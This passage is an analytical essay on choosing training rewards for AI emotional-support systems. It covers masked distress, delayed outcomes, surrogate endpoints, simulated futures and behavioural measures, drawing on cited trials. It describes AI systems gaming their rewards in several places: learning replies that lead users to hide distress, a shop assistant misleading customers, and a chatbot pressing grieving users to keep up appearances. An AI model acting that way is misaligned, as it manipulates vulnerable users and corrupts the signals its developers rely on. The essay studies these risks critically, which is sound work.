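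None of these ratings captures what a user stopped saying, and the measure of tone in Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations would miss it too. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) includes the instructions for the model that rated users' messages. The model had to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion expressed, on five steps from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and rate a message neutral if it had no clear emotional signs. Under these rules, the score of someone who begins with "I can't stop crying" and ends by asking for a pasta recipe would rise by at least half a point, even if they felt no better.

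The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a message to rate as positive. That rating suits a study of expressed language but would be dangerous as a training reward. Of the study's 131,484 emotional conversations, the researchers compared early and late messages only in those where the user had sent at least six messages. The most common result was no change, and large changes were rare. Anthropic found it reassuring that conversations did not typically become steadily more negative, but it did not follow individual users over time.

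### The unobserved step

Rewarded masking happens only if people hide distress, some replies make them hide more of it, and hiding more raises the reward. There is good evidence that people hide distress, at least from clinicians and on official forms. When a score is based on displayed emotion, hiding more distress raises it almost automatically, as Anthropic's rating instructions illustrate. If some replies do lead people to hide more, the experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a model would learn to use them during training, even if they worked on only a few users.

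None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's replies change how much people hide. They plausibly do, since people report keeping quiet to avoid judgement or an unwanted referral, and a reply can signal either. But those reports come from surveys and from dealings with other people, not from an experiment that varied a chatbot's replies and compared what users told it with how they felt. Training on users' approval has gone wrong in simulation and probably in a released product, but it is still an inference that a system can learn from it to make people conceal distress. Testing this would require a second measure of the same people, one that a soothing reply can't improve just by ending the subject.

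## Do later outcomes correct the error?

A developer who doesn't trust the mood a user shows at the end of a chat could ask again a few weeks later. By then the user is no longer trying to end a conversation politely, and any relief that came only from distraction has had time to fade. The woman who moved on to her weekend plans might now report that she still cries most nights. But waiting helps less when the reason for hiding distress lasts, since someone who keeps quiet because she fears a referral will probably still fear it next month.

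### Two trials with a follow-up

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 adults, who broadly matched the UK population, to nine groups. Each person talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete advice or included personal details about the user. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation and straight after it, and about 95% returned to do so again two to three weeks later.

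Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said at the follow-up that they had taken the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. But they ended up no better off than the hobby group. Their score on ten combined questionnaires was 0.09 points lower right after the conversation and 0.02 points lower at the follow-up, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Discussing a problem is therefore unlikely to have a large lasting benefit over discussing hobbies, though a small one is possible.

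A system trained on the immediate score would learn to favor hobbies over problems as a subject, and this change of subject is what makes masking raise the score. On the later score, the two subjects rate about the same, so the system is no longer rewarded for steering people away from their troubles, but it isn't rewarded for staying with those troubles either.

Rewarding advice that people act on would capture an effect on their lives, but it would mostly measure influence. In the trial, people who took the advice reported larger gains in well-being. This was equally true of people who took advice about hobbies, so the link may reflect who takes advice more than what the advice does. The rate at which people took advice also stayed above 60% for the most serious problems and the most consequential suggestions.

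Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy.

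People in the emotional group rated their mood before and after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions left them feeling 2.53 percentage points better than the relationship-avoiding ones, although that difference faded over the month. After four weeks, the two kinds of AI had produced no difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05 (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). A developer who trained on mood after each chat would have chosen the relationship-seeking versions, even though they did no more for people's emotional health after a month than the relationship-avoiding ones.

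The same thing happened to people's opinions of the AI. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues warn that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

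People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have done less good than the policy ones. But people in the emotional group also said they felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the AI, and that difference more than doubled over the month. If daily practice at talking about feelings made them more candid on the final questionnaire, some of the apparent harm could be distress they had not reported before. The trial can't separate these explanations, because its measure of emotional health was also a self-report.

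Both trials rely largely on self-reports. Kirk and colleagues included one behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but it measured attachment rather than distress. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had taken the advice but didn't verify their answers. We can't tell from either trial how much distress people hid at the follow-up.

Both studies also sampled the general population, where many people have little distress to relieve. Trials with more distressed people have found larger benefits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al.) describes a trial that assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's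 *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) also reports improvements in anxiety and depression in a randomised trial with distressed university students. So later outcomes can show a benefit, at least when the system is built to relieve distress and its users have room to improve.

The developer's choice of later outcome also matters. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 students a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging, but the app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. A reward based on positive feelings would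 have counted the app as a success even though it did not measurably reduce distress.

### How many people a small effect needs

Differences of a few hundredths of a standard deviation take a lot of people to detect. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often a trial finds a difference when none exists. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The numerator is about 15.7. For the 0.06 difference between emotional and political conversations, d² is 0.0036, so each group needs about 4,360 people.

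Researchers can reduce that number by measuring everyone at the start and adjusting for those scores. If starting and final scores correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that factor is 0.51, and the trial needs about 2,220 people per group.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People per group, no adjustment | People per group, adjusting for a baseline that correlates 0.7 |
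| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 2,220 |
| 0.03 | 17,440 | 8,900 |

Kirk and colleagues detected a difference of 0.06 with only about 1,000 people per group, so the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.01 to 0.11. The range would have been even wider if the correlation between starting measures and final scores had been 0.7, so the correlation in their study was probably higher.

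If users mask half of their improvement or decline while the noise in their answers stays the same, a real difference of 0.06 is measured as 0.03, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 4,360 people per group, but getting them to answer honestly weeks later is harder. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and raised the rate to £18 for the follow-up. If only 64% of people answer, as at the online clinic that Karin and colleagues studied, the company has to enrol about 6,800 per group to end up with 4,360. Enrolling more people restores the precision, but the data will still lack answers from those who left because they felt worse.

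### Which reply gets the credit?

A trial only has to show whether one version of a system works better than another. Training also requires working out which replies to make more likely, and a single outcome after four weeks gives very little information about that. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem.

Participants in the four-week trial had about 20 conversations each. If each conversation contained ten replies from the AI, a participant received about 200 replies before the single final questionnaire. Perhaps one good question in the second week helped someone, and the other 199 replies did nothing. The simplest training method would still give all 200 the same credit. It would also credit or blame them for the effects of outside events, such as a new job or a row with a sister.

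If the 200 replies together improve someone's health by 0.06 standard deviations and contribute equally, each one improves it by 0.0003. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small would take about 174 million people per group. Training can pool the effects of similar replies across many users, so it doesn't need to measure every reply separately. Life events unrelated to the AI also average out over enough people. But health outcomes are still a faint signal compared with a thumbs-up, which arrives within seconds and refers to one reply.

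Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that a reward given only at the end of a conversation can be too sparse. Switching to outcomes a month later makes this problem much worse, and the obvious remedy is to add back immediate emotional feedback, the signal developers were trying to avoid.

Delayed feedback also applies to an old system. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update long before a ten-week outcome could have been measured, and that outcome would have mixed the update's effects with those of whatever users talked to next. A developer can keep some users on one version for the whole period, but those users will be exposed for longer if that version is harmful.

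### Scores that improve by themselves

Distress scores often fall over time even if nobody helps. People tend to look for support when they feel unusually bad, and they usually feel closer to normal later, an effect called regression to the mean. If a system is rewarded for each user's improvement since sign-up, it will be rewarded for this change even though it didn't cause it.

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied users of Ash, a mental health chatbot built by the New York company Slingshot AI. The study had no control group, and the latest version of the paper follows 299 American adults for up to a year. To be included, people had to score at least 10 on a standard questionnaire for depression or anxiety. The average score on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, was about 15.5 at the start. An earlier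 version of the paper, with nearly the same participants, reports that the average fell by 5.3 points to 10.2 after ten weeks.

Regression to the mean could explain part of that fall. Suppose that everyone who might sign up averages 9 on the questionnaire, and that their scores at the start and ten weeks later correlate at 0.7. We would then expect a group selected for its high starting average of 15.5 to average 9 + 0.7 × (15.5 − 9), or about 13.6, ten weeks later without any help. That is a fall of about 2 points, more than a third of what the study found. The 9 and the 0.7 are guesses, and without a control group there is no way to replace them with the right numbers.

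Hull and colleagues compare their results with published figures for placebo effects, spontaneous recovery and control groups in therapy trials. Ash's users improved more than any of these figures would predict, which makes it less likely that Ash had no effect. But the comparison figures come from different people, recruited in different ways. Also, about a quarter of the participants in the earlier version were in therapy, and over a third were taking psychiatric medication.

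Repeated questioning can lower scores too. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, 2018) describes four field experiments in which the researchers randomly varied when people started a series of surveys. At the same point in the calendar, people answering for the first time reported more than people who had answered before, especially more negative feelings and physical symptoms. Shrout and colleagues think the first answers are probably too high, so part of a later fall can come from the questionnaire rather than from a change in the person's life.

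A developer therefore can't just subtract each user's first score from the last. Asking more often, for example with brief mood questions sent to a phone, provides more data but also gives users more practice at answering. A randomised comparison group that answers the same questions on the same days removes most of the problem, because its scores should fall for the same reasons. But it won't remove differences in how users answer that are caused by the AI. If one version of a chatbot responds to every worrying answer with a crisis message, its users may learn to tick lower numbers sooner than users of another version.

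Dropout is the other difficulty. In both trials, about nine in ten participants or more reached the end, and dropout did not differ between groups. However, the participants were paid volunteers, unlike ordinary app users. Hull and colleagues included only people who had filled in at least one follow-up, which excludes anyone who tried Ash once and never came back. Their figures for deterioration over six weeks, about 2% on either questionnaire, cover 217 of the 299 participants.

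The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, whose author is a consultant to Slingshot, notes that 47% of participants in the earlier version did not complete every assessment and that the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Hull and colleagues tested whether the missing answers changed their results and found no significant difference. This is reassuring only if the data the researchers had on participants explains why some stopped answering.

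The averages also combine participants with different outcomes. In the latest version, 57.2% were in a group whose symptoms hardly changed, 37.1% improved gradually and 5.7% improved fast. So the study can show that many people kept using Ash, that symptoms fell on average among those who stayed, and that few of those measured got worse, but not how much of the fall Ash caused. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, an article from Slingshot's computing supplier, Nebius, reports that 76% of users had lower depression scores and calls the improvements comparable to traditional therapy. But when scores fluctuate, close to half of the people whose health hasn't changed will also score lower the second time.

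### Predicting the outcome early

Waiting for long-term results is slow and expensive, so researchers in medicine and economics often use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. A heart trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. For a support system, the surrogate could be the tone of the last few messages or a mood rating the next morning. The developer would use data from past users to learn how the surrogate relates to distress three months later, then reward the system when the predicted distress is low.

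Prediction alone doesn't make a good surrogate. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that some of these drugs did suppress the heartbeats and also killed more patients than a placebo did. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know someone's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their outcome. In symbols,

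P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the later outcome, S the surrogate and T the treatment. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate.

One measurement rarely passes this test, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several. The method predicts the long-term outcome from many early measurements, using data on people whose outcomes are already known. It then compares the predictions for people who did and didn't get the treatment. For a job-training programme in California, researchers would have needed only a year and a half to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method requires the early measurements, taken together, to pass Prentice's test, and their relationship to later outcomes to be the same in the old data as in the new.

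A system that teaches users to mask their distress breaks both assumptions. Suppose past users always hid a quarter of their distress. Shown distress of 6 then meant felt distress of 8, and shown distress of 3 meant felt distress of 4, so the developer learns to divide shown distress by 0.75. The table shows the results of applying that rule to three users who all start with a felt distress of 8 and hide a quarter of it, assuming that felt distress stays at its new level until the follow-up.

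| What the new system does | Shown distress after the chat | Predicted felt distress | Actual felt distress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves the user's distress | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gets the user to hide three quarters of it | 2 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Relieves some distress and gets the user to open up fully | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The prediction is right for the first user, because the system changed how she felt without changing her openness. For the second, it gives an improvement of 5.3 points, although she did not improve. Her shown distress fell by only 4 points, so the surrogate has widened the Goodhart gap. A shown distress of 2 corresponded to a felt distress of 2.7 under the old system but corresponds to 8 under the new one, so knowing which system she used makes her outcome much easier to predict. Adding further measurements, such as the number of sad words or a mood rating in the app, won't help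 if the system lowers all of them by making users less open.

The developer can check for this by following a random sample of the new system's users for the full three months and comparing predictions with results. This is a good idea, but the developer would have to pause training regularly to repeat the check, since each round of training can change the relationship again. The check can also miss the error if users hide their distress in the later measurement. Suppose the second user hides three quarters of her distress on the final questionnaire too, so she reports 2. If the developer had trained the surrogate to predict reported distress, it would have predicted 2, and the check would find nothing wrong.

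Users could easily hide their distress in a later questionnaire too if it appears in the same app as the chatbot. In the Ash study, users filled in their assessments in the app. Someone who is used to telling the app that she's fine may say the same in the questionnaire. A later outcome is most useful for detecting masking when it also comes from a different source, or at least from a setting where the user has less reason to hide.

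### Simulating the future

Another way to avoid the wait is to have a model simulate what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because people giving ordinary feedback rate advice before they know how it turns out. In one of their settings, an AI shop assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers about whether a product had the features they wanted. The customers were pleased until they found out. With hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a plausible account of what happened after the purchase before giving a rating, so misleading the customer no longer earns a good one.

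This reduced the deception in simulations of shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, and in tests with human participants. Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method can help even when the AI's own model of the world generates the simulated outcomes. A developer can produce these outcomes in seconds and attach each one to a single conversation, which greatly reduces the credit assignment problem.

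The approach could carry over fairly well to some kinds of support. A simulated future for the person who dreads letters about a debt could include whether they opened the letters and what the lender did next. A pleasant conversation that left the letters unopened would then get a poor rating. The approach works less well for grief, because the simulator has no fact to reveal comparable to whether a customer's television has the promised feature. It has to predict how the person feels the following week from what they said, so if "I'm fine, thanks" usually comes before a good week in its training data, it will predict a good week.

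Yang, Chen and Wang (2025) apply a related idea to emotional support in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Future-Oriented Rewards*. In their method, RLFF-ESC, language models simulate how a conversation might continue after each candidate reply and score the result. A reward model learns to predict those scores, and the support system trains on the predictions. RLFF-ESC beat existing methods on two public sets of support conversations, both in reply quality and in how often it reached the conversation's goal.

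This method simulates the rest of the conversation, not the following month. Looking ahead a few turns should still help, because a question about the nights may make the user's next message sadder but a later one calmer. But if the simulated user stops talking about her sister and chats happily about the weekend, the method will score that as a good ending too. It can correct for masking only if the reward depends on distress that the simulated user's words don't reveal, which developers can't observe in real people.

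### What Ash learns from

In its July 2025 launch announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, Slingshot AI says that Ash improves from "both immediate and longer-term signals", but it doesn't define either.

The article by Nebius describes a reward with three parts. The most heavily weighted part is a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts and meant to favour replies that lead to good long-term outcomes. The second part combines real users' ratings, cues in their language and actions such as returning to the app. In the third, a general-purpose language model compares replies.

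The experts judge which reply will help in the long run, but they don't measure whether it did. Their judgement may well be better than a user's thumbs-up, and Slingshot says it wants Ash to challenge people instead of telling them what they want to hear. Slingshot collects later symptom scores, but neither company's account lists them as part of the reward. Leaving them out may be sensible, since a questionnaire that isn't used in training can serve as a held-out measure. It also means that Ash isn't an example of a system trained on measured later outcomes.

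Returning to the app is the only signal Nebius names that clearly comes later, and it is ambiguous. A person may return because the last conversation helped, or stop because she feels better. In the earlier version of the Ash study, 22.3% of those who quit before six weeks had improved before they left, and a reward for returning would count all of them as failures. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants grew sadder about their conversations ending even as they liked the AI less. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If these people keep coming back, the reward would count them as successes.

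## Can daily functioning and behaviour stand in for what people say?

A user who tells an app that she's fine may still be missing work and sleeping four hours a night. Behaviour looks like a promising second source of feedback because hiding distress in a week of sleep, movement and appointments takes much more effort than hiding it in a chat. But behaviour can also mislead, since people can function well while they are suffering or still function badly while they are recovering.

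### Questionnaires, events and sensors

A functional measure records how well someone manages work, relationships, self-care and daily tasks. On the World Health Organization's questionnaire, WHODAS 2.0, people rate how much difficulty they had over the past 30 days in six areas, including getting around, getting along with others and taking part in community life. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale has only five questions, on which people rate from 0 to 8 how much a problem interferes with work, running a home, social leisure, private leisure and close relationships.

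Both are self-reports, so a user can hide distress from them too. She may find it easier to admit to unwashed dishes than to despair, but someone afraid of losing her job has a reason to hide both. WHODAS is also slow to reflect change because it covers the past 30 days. If someone's difficulties ended a week ago, more than three quarters of that period was still bad.

Recorded events, such as attendance at work, missed appointments and emergency visits, don't depend on what the user says. But many are too rare to train on. Suppose 2% of users go to an emergency department in any three months, and a better system would cut that to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Events are also ambiguous. Going to hospital may be the best decision a person in danger can make, and a reward that subtracted points for it would favour replies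 that talk people out of going.

Phones and wearables collect passive data by recording behaviour without asking the user anything. *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder* (2026) used these devices to track five signs of depression in 297 people: disturbed sleep, low activity, changes in heart rate variability, more screen time and social withdrawal. The study measured withdrawal as fewer calls and texts and less time in conversations picked up by a microphone. Poor sleep shows up in the data the next morning, but any related worsening of depression may take longer to appear. *Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches* cites a study that linked Fitbit sleep data to worsening depression over the following two weeks.

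### A reward based on steps

Health researchers have already trained systems on behaviour. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a trial in US veterans with chronic back pain, and the team published the results in 2022. All 278 patients were offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on thoughts and habits. In one group, a therapist offered a 45-minute phone call every week. In the other, an algorithm chose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message from the therapist. The algorithm learned from patients' answers to short daily automated calls.

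The original plan was to reward the algorithm only for step counts from a pedometer. Piette and colleagues considered steps an objective measure of physical function and a direct target of the therapy. They also warned that people's own accounts of their activity contain random errors and a bias towards looking good. But the reward in the trial's data was broader, as Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, describe:

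reward = change in steps (0 to 0.5) + answers about pain interference (0 to 0.5) − cost of therapist time

Pain interference is how much pain gets in the way of daily life. The algorithm's reward was reduced by 0.02 for a short call and 0.06 for a long one, so it gained from choosing a long call only if that call helped noticeably more than a short one. Half of the possible reward came from what patients said. Under the original plan, patients also entered their step counts by phone, so the objective half depended on their honesty too.

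According to the trial's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, the group with the algorithm did at least as well on a disability questionnaire after three months as the group offered only therapist calls. After six months, 37% of patients in the algorithm group had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% in the other group. The algorithm group used less than half the therapist time, and 82% of its patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the other group.

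The disability questionnaire was a held-out measure because it was not part of the reward, but it was also a self-report. The trial still doesn't show that rewarding steps caused the benefit, because the algorithm's patients also got daily automated calls and more of them finished the course. More importantly for emotional support, the algorithm decided only how much of a therapist's time each patient got, so it couldn't learn, as a chatbot could, which sentences make people walk more or complain less. The plan also excluded people who were suicidal or severely depressed.

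Other trials show that a system can learn to increase activity, but not that people feel better as a result. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* analysed data from 7,711 people. Those with the learning system increased their daily steps by about 290 more than the control group in the first month and 200 more in the second. In a much smaller pilot, *Feasibility and Acceptability of Mobile Phone–Based Auto-Personalized Physical Activity Recommendations* (Rabbi, Aung and colleagues, 2018) tested an app that suggested activities to ten people with chronic pain. A review, *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, reports that they walked 4.9 minutes more a day but that their back pain improved no more than it otherwise would have. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but if the reward had been based on walking, the pilot would have counted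 as a success.

### Toothbrushing and cannabis

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, has a reward that sits much closer to its target. An algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush, and a sensor in the toothbrush measures what happens. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality Q and the reward R as

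Q = min(B − P, 180)

R = Q − C

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing, P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard, and C is a cost for sending a message. The cap of 180 means that the algorithm gains nothing from getting people to brush for more than three minutes.

The cost C applies only when the algorithm sends a message to a user who has recently received messages at more than about 80% of the possible times, or more than about half if she already brushes well. Trella and colleagues expected that too many messages would annoy people or lose their effect, making later messages less useful. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, according to *SigmaScheduling* (2025).

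A support system could borrow both ideas. A cap would stop its reward from rising when a user works ten hours instead of eight, and a penalty like C could discourage it from nagging. But C is based on the number of messages, not on how annoying the user finds them, and Trella and colleagues still judge the algorithm by brushing quality alone. Someone who hated the messages but brushed well would count as a success. That may be acceptable for dental care, but in emotional support, making the user feel harassed is itself a failure.

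MiWaves, an app meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, rewarded its algorithm for users' engagement, not for lower cannabis use. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-day trial with 122 participants, in which the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a message. The reward was 0 if the person ignored the app, 1 if they browsed it for more than ten seconds, 2 if they completed a check-in, and 3 if they also said they had thought about or used any of the app's suggestions.

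The reward was therefore engagement, and the trial explicitly assumed that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, give a second reason: researchers need people to stay engaged so they can assess afterwards whether the messages worked. Both reasons are sensible, but rewarding engagement is very different from rewarding reduced cannabis use. The algorithm could receive the maximum reward for someone who used cannabis every day but completed every check-in, and would receive none for someone who gave up cannabis and deleted the app.

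Participants reported their cannabis use at each check-in, but the algorithm used those answers only to help decide when to send messages. Rewarding it for reported abstinence would have created a different problem, because it would have been rewarded whenever people under-reported their use. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that the trial gave every participant the app. Without a comparison group, even a fall in cannabis use could not have confirmed that engagement caused it.

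### Predicting mood from a phone

A developer could train a model to estimate a user's mood from all the sensor data together, instead of rewarding steps or sleep directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested this idea on 497 students at a US university. They collected phone and Fitbit data and short weekly surveys for ten weeks each year from 2018 to 2021. They then checked whether 18 algorithms could be used to identify, from the previous four weeks of data, students who had reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

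The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of symptomatic reports that an algorithm correctly identifies and the share of other reports that it correctly identifies as not symptomatic. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Highest score by any algorithm | Score of the algorithm that did best within one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same students, later in the same year | 0.691 | 0.691 |
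| A year left out of training | 0.547 | 0.502 |
| Before the pandemic to after it, and the reverse | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| Same students in a different year | 0.573 | 0.494 |

The algorithm that did best within a single year's data was no better than guessing on data from a year it had not been trained on. For 100 reports with symptoms and 100 without, a score of 0.691 means about 138 right answers and 0.547 means about 109, compared with about 100 from guessing.

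Lockdown helps explain the drop, because it cut students' daily steps by nearly half whether or not they were depressed. Routines also differ a lot from person to person. A simple model trained on 50 days of data from each student matched other days to the right one of 705 yearly records 46% of the time. This also suggests that such data would be hard to anonymise. *PULSE* (2026) similarly notes that 500 steps may mean different things for people with different habits.

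Newer research has not solved the problem. *PULSE* cites work in which pooling several datasets helped inconsistently, and *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than among students. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* combined psychiatric outpatients with students and found that its models relied heavily on differences between the two groups, so a model can look accurate in such a sample partly by distinguishing students from patients.

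Support systems also need to detect change, which is harder than telling depressed people from others. A systematic review, *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, found only nine studies that had followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. The studies had between 45 and 2,200 participants, and only one distinguished between states such as worsening, relapse and recovery. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study, found that sensor data improved on predictions from a simple personal baseline for some participants. But the results varied widely between people, and the researchers concluded that the improvements alone did not justify immediate clinical use.

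Better accuracy might not reveal masked distress either, because these models usually learn from self-reports. If a student sleeps badly but hides her distress in the weekly survey, the training data will link her bad sleep with being well. A model could still detect her distress if most people who sleep that way answer honestly, because it would predict distress despite her answer. But if a model is barely better than guessing on new people, its predictions will also conflict with many truthful answers.

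### The nurse and the mourner

Even perfectly accurate sensors and records could mislead a developer about a nurse who works every shift, answers her messages and sleeps seven hours a night, but cries in the car park before driving home. Her attendance and phone data would look normal. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale might show that she has stopped enjoying her evenings, but only if she admits it. A system rewarded for her attendance would earn nothing extra for helping her, because her attendance can't improve, and it would lose reward if good support led her to take the sick leave she needs.

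The opposite error could affect the woman whose sister died. In the first month, she takes two weeks off work, sleeps badly and turns down invitations. She has also begun to talk about her sister with their mother, and she dreads the nights a little less. Her felt distress has fallen from 8 to 6, but her working hours, steps and phone calls have also fallen. A model trained to detect depression might well classify her as getting worse.

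A randomised comparison group removes only part of this error. If one version of a system makes it easier for people to take time off and the other encourages them to return early, the second will score better on attendance. Timing also matters, because being unable to work or see friends is much more worrying after a year than in the first month.

### Pressure to keep up appearances

A chatbot rewarded for users' daily functioning could learn to get people back to work early. It might praise a mourner for being strong enough to return, describe work as a healthy distraction, or keep reminding her how much her colleagues rely on her. These replies sound supportive, and some people would welcome them, but a chatbot that used them on everyone would push some users to hide their distress from the people around them as well as from the chatbot.

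A simple model shows why this could pay. Suppose a functioning score A depends on felt distress F and on the extra effort E that a person puts into keeping going:

A = 10 − F/2 + E

The table uses invented numbers for someone who starts with a felt distress of 8.

| What the system does | Felt distress | Extra effort | Functioning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Relieves some distress | 6 | 0 | 7 |
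| Presses her to keep up appearances | 9 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Helps her return to activities she values | 6 | 2 | 9 |

When an AI is scored on the daily functioning of a user who hides her distress, it gets a higher score for pressing her to keep going than for relieving her distress, even though the pressure leaves her feeling worse than before. A wearable would not correct this error, because she really is going to work and the score understates the harm this does to her.

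The pain trial, Oralytics and MiWaves provide no evidence that this happens, since their algorithms did not write open-ended replies. But the pain trial's plan shows how a target can keep rising. It set each patient's daily walking goal at the previous week's average plus 10%, so someone who exactly met eight weekly goals in a row would end up walking more than twice as far. The goals applied to both groups, and the therapy also taught pacing, or spreading activity out instead of overdoing it. As an example of a safeguard that experts might add, the plan described a rule under which the algorithm would recommend two long sessions with a therapist if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. A drop in functioning would then bring more help, whereas a chatbot might respond to it with more encouragement to carry on.

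### When activity is the treatment

The last row of the table gives the best argument for rewarding behaviour. Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, starts from the idea that depressed people often withdraw from activities that used to give them pleasure or a sense of achievement, and that withdrawing deepens their low mood. Therapists help people plan such activities and do them before they feel like it, on the theory that their mood will then improve. If the theory holds for a user, more activity is a cause of recovery, and rewarding the system for it encourages useful support. The pain programme included behavioural activation as one of its skills.

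The argument applies best to people who have stopped doing things they value and could safely resume them gradually. A man who used to enjoy choir practice but has spent three weeks in bed may benefit from a system that helps him get there on Thursday, even if he would rather stay at home. A rise in his daily step count and time spent with others could be an early sign of recovery.

It applies much less to the nurse, who is already active and may be using work to avoid her feelings. Behavioural activation treats avoidance as part of the problem, so a therapist would want to know what an activity does for her, which a step counter or attendance record can't show. A walk with a friend might help the mourner, while an early return to full-time work might not, even if it involved more steps.

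In the invented numbers, the system gets the most reward for helping someone return to activities she values, so training would favour that when possible. When it isn't possible, because she is already busy or the available activities don't help, the system still gets more reward for pressing her to keep going than for relieving her distress. Functioning rises in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence of how she feels to tell them apart.

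## Can clinicians, relatives or friends see what the user hides?

A clinician who met the nurse could ask how she feels after a shift, and her husband might notice that she comes home with red eyes. Either could tell a developer something that isn't in her attendance record or chats. But developers who consult clinicians often ask them to rate the chatbot's replies rather than assess the user's condition.

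Rating the AI's replies is faster and cheaper than rating the user's condition. A clinician can read a conversation in minutes without meeting the user, but needs an interview to rate the user's condition and at least two to measure a change. However, a good reply doesn't always help, so a high rating doesn't show that the user got better.

### Rating the reply

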